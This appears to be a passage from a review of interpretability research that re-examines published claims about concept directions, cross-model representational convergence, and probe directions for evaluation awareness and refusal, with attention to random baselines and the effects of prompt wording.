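On a related measure that has a random baseline for every model, concept directions lay clearly closer to the low-variance end than the baseline in 14 of the 17 models. There was almost no difference in the two Llama 3.2 models, and in OLMoE the concept directions lay closer to the high-variance end than the baseline.

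Subtraction could cause part of this by cancelling the high-variance content that paired words share. To rule that out, Acharya's team used classifiers and learned features, which don't involve subtraction. But the classifier score in Qwen2.5 3B is barely below random, so we can't tell how much of the effect in that model comes from subtraction. The result for unembedding vectors is better supported. Differences between related words, such as "king" and "queen", lay along high-variance eigenvectors, while differences between random words from the same vocabulary did not.

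### Do different models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024: models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. For evidence, they gave language models captions and vision models the matching images, then measured how similarly the two kinds of model arranged the same 1,024 items.

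In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger models would look more alike by chance. First, larger models usually have wider activations. If two unrelated sets of activations have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, each with variance 1, the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix, estimated from n items, sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average instead of zero. The chance level of linear CKA, a common similarity measure, therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by n. Second, larger models have more layers, and the original analysis reported the most similar pair of layers, so larger models had more chances to produce a high score.

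To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recomputed the similarity of every pair of layers and kept the maximum. If τ is the 95th percentile of these maxima and s is the real result, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. A raw similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, but 0.44 if τ is 0.1.

Across 204 pairs of models, calibration greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole arrangement. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. This measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide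 the model is. The pattern was similar for video models.

More capable models therefore agree increasingly on which items are close together, but there is much less evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement. Even among neighbours, agreement on exact distances did not hold up when re-tested. Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because models that shared a complete geometry would also share neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is also consistent with some global convergence. Their p-values assume that any caption could be swapped with any other, so groups of related items would need a more restricted shuffle.

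### Directions for evaluation awareness and refusal

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that measured evaluation awareness rises predictably with model size across 15 models. In 2026, Manek reported that it falls with size across 11 models, and found that the layer with the strongest signal shifts with size. Both computed a direction from the difference between prompts that suggest an evaluation and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then measured how well it separated other prompts at the best layer.

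In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much a probe direction depends on the prompt's wording. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 contrasts, keeping the task text identical. Directions from the same contrast but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts had an average cosine of 0.375.

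Some of those contrasts share one of their two wordings, which raises the average. In Noël's breakdown, 27.3% of the variation in the directions comes from what all the contrasts have in common, so two contrasts with no shared wording should have a cosine of about 0.27, an angle of 74 degrees. If the wordings were a random sample, a direction from one contrast would be about 58 degrees from the direction for unlimited wordings. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with that direction would take about 24 contrasts with separate wordings. As with repeated templates, the near-perfect split-half agreement does not measure this error.

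Changing the wording could also reverse the published trend. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the correlation also took both signs in two other model families. Both published results fall within the range that Noël obtained by changing only the wording.

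Noël then applied sign flips to Manek's 204 contrast pairs. Across four models and two prompt formats, directions from the flipped pairs reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published score exceeded the flipped average by two standard deviations in only three of the eight cases, each with a different model. The flipped directions probably didn't score well mainly because they resembled the originals, since random vectors unrelated to the pairs scored about as high. Flipped directions can still resemble the originals, as in the steering tests. Manek's directions had a split-half agreement of 0.93, which implies a τ² of about 7.6 and a typical cosine of about 0.34 between flipped and original directions.

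The test prompts are a more likely cause. The evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions, and the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words distinguished them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a direction could score well by tracking style alone.

Noël extended the sign-flip test to refusal. Only three of 11 combinations of model and concept, including refusal and evaluation awareness, passed. For refusal, this is weak evidence against the direction, because the scores for separating the prompts were already close to the maximum, leaving the real direction little room to beat a flipped one.

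Chaudhary's correlation between score and size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, although Noël could not run the sign-flip test on those models. Manek's claim about layers held up less well. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%, so these data are not enough to tell whether the best layer shifts with model size. Noël contacted both groups about inconsistencies in some of the released files but reports no response.

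### Other re-tests

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a direction to people's choices between pairs of responses. After random label flips, the refitted direction had a cosine of 0.004 with the original in one dataset and −0.011 in another, and it predicted new choices no better than guessing, so the direction clearly depended on the labels. For its claims about individual concepts, the paper uses a baseline that is easier to beat, isotropic directions in 4,096 dimensions. Even so, sycophancy and safety were significantly aligned with only one of the three reward directions it examined.

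*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether a concept such as number has the same direction in different sets of images. Its baseline replaces matched pairs, such as two and three of the same object, with random pairs from the same data. Models trained on labelled images had consistent directions within one set of images but only sometimes between sets. CLIP, which is trained on captioned images, had consistent directions in almost every case.

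A concept's direction can also be stable across layers for reasons unrelated to the concept. Gangloff found that the vectors for mathematical concepts had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers, but vectors from 90 randomly chosen texts gave the same values. The stability is therefore a general property of the activations and doesn't show that the model preserves each concept. The pattern of similarities between concepts was more stable, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

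As of December 2026, no one appears to have run a comparable re-test of the published directions for persona traits or emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task).

### The unknown survival rate

Nobody appears to have systematically counted how many published claims about concept geometry hold up against stricter baselines. We can't estimate the share from the cases above, because researchers chose most of them after finding a reason for doubt. Suppose 80 of 100 published claims are sound, and sceptics re-test 10% of the sound claims and half of the unsound ones. They would re-test eight sound claims and ten unsound ones, so even with perfect tests, only 44% of the re-tested claims would hold up, compared with 80% of all claims.

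Other kinds of selection could raise the figure. Noël could re-analyse only studies whose data had been released, and researchers who release data may be more careful. The count would also depend on what counts as one claim and what counts as a failure, since Park's paper contains several claims with different outcomes, and failing a weak test does not make a claim false. A useful estimate would require a random sample of papers, a fixed list of claims from each, and baselines chosen before anyone saw the results.
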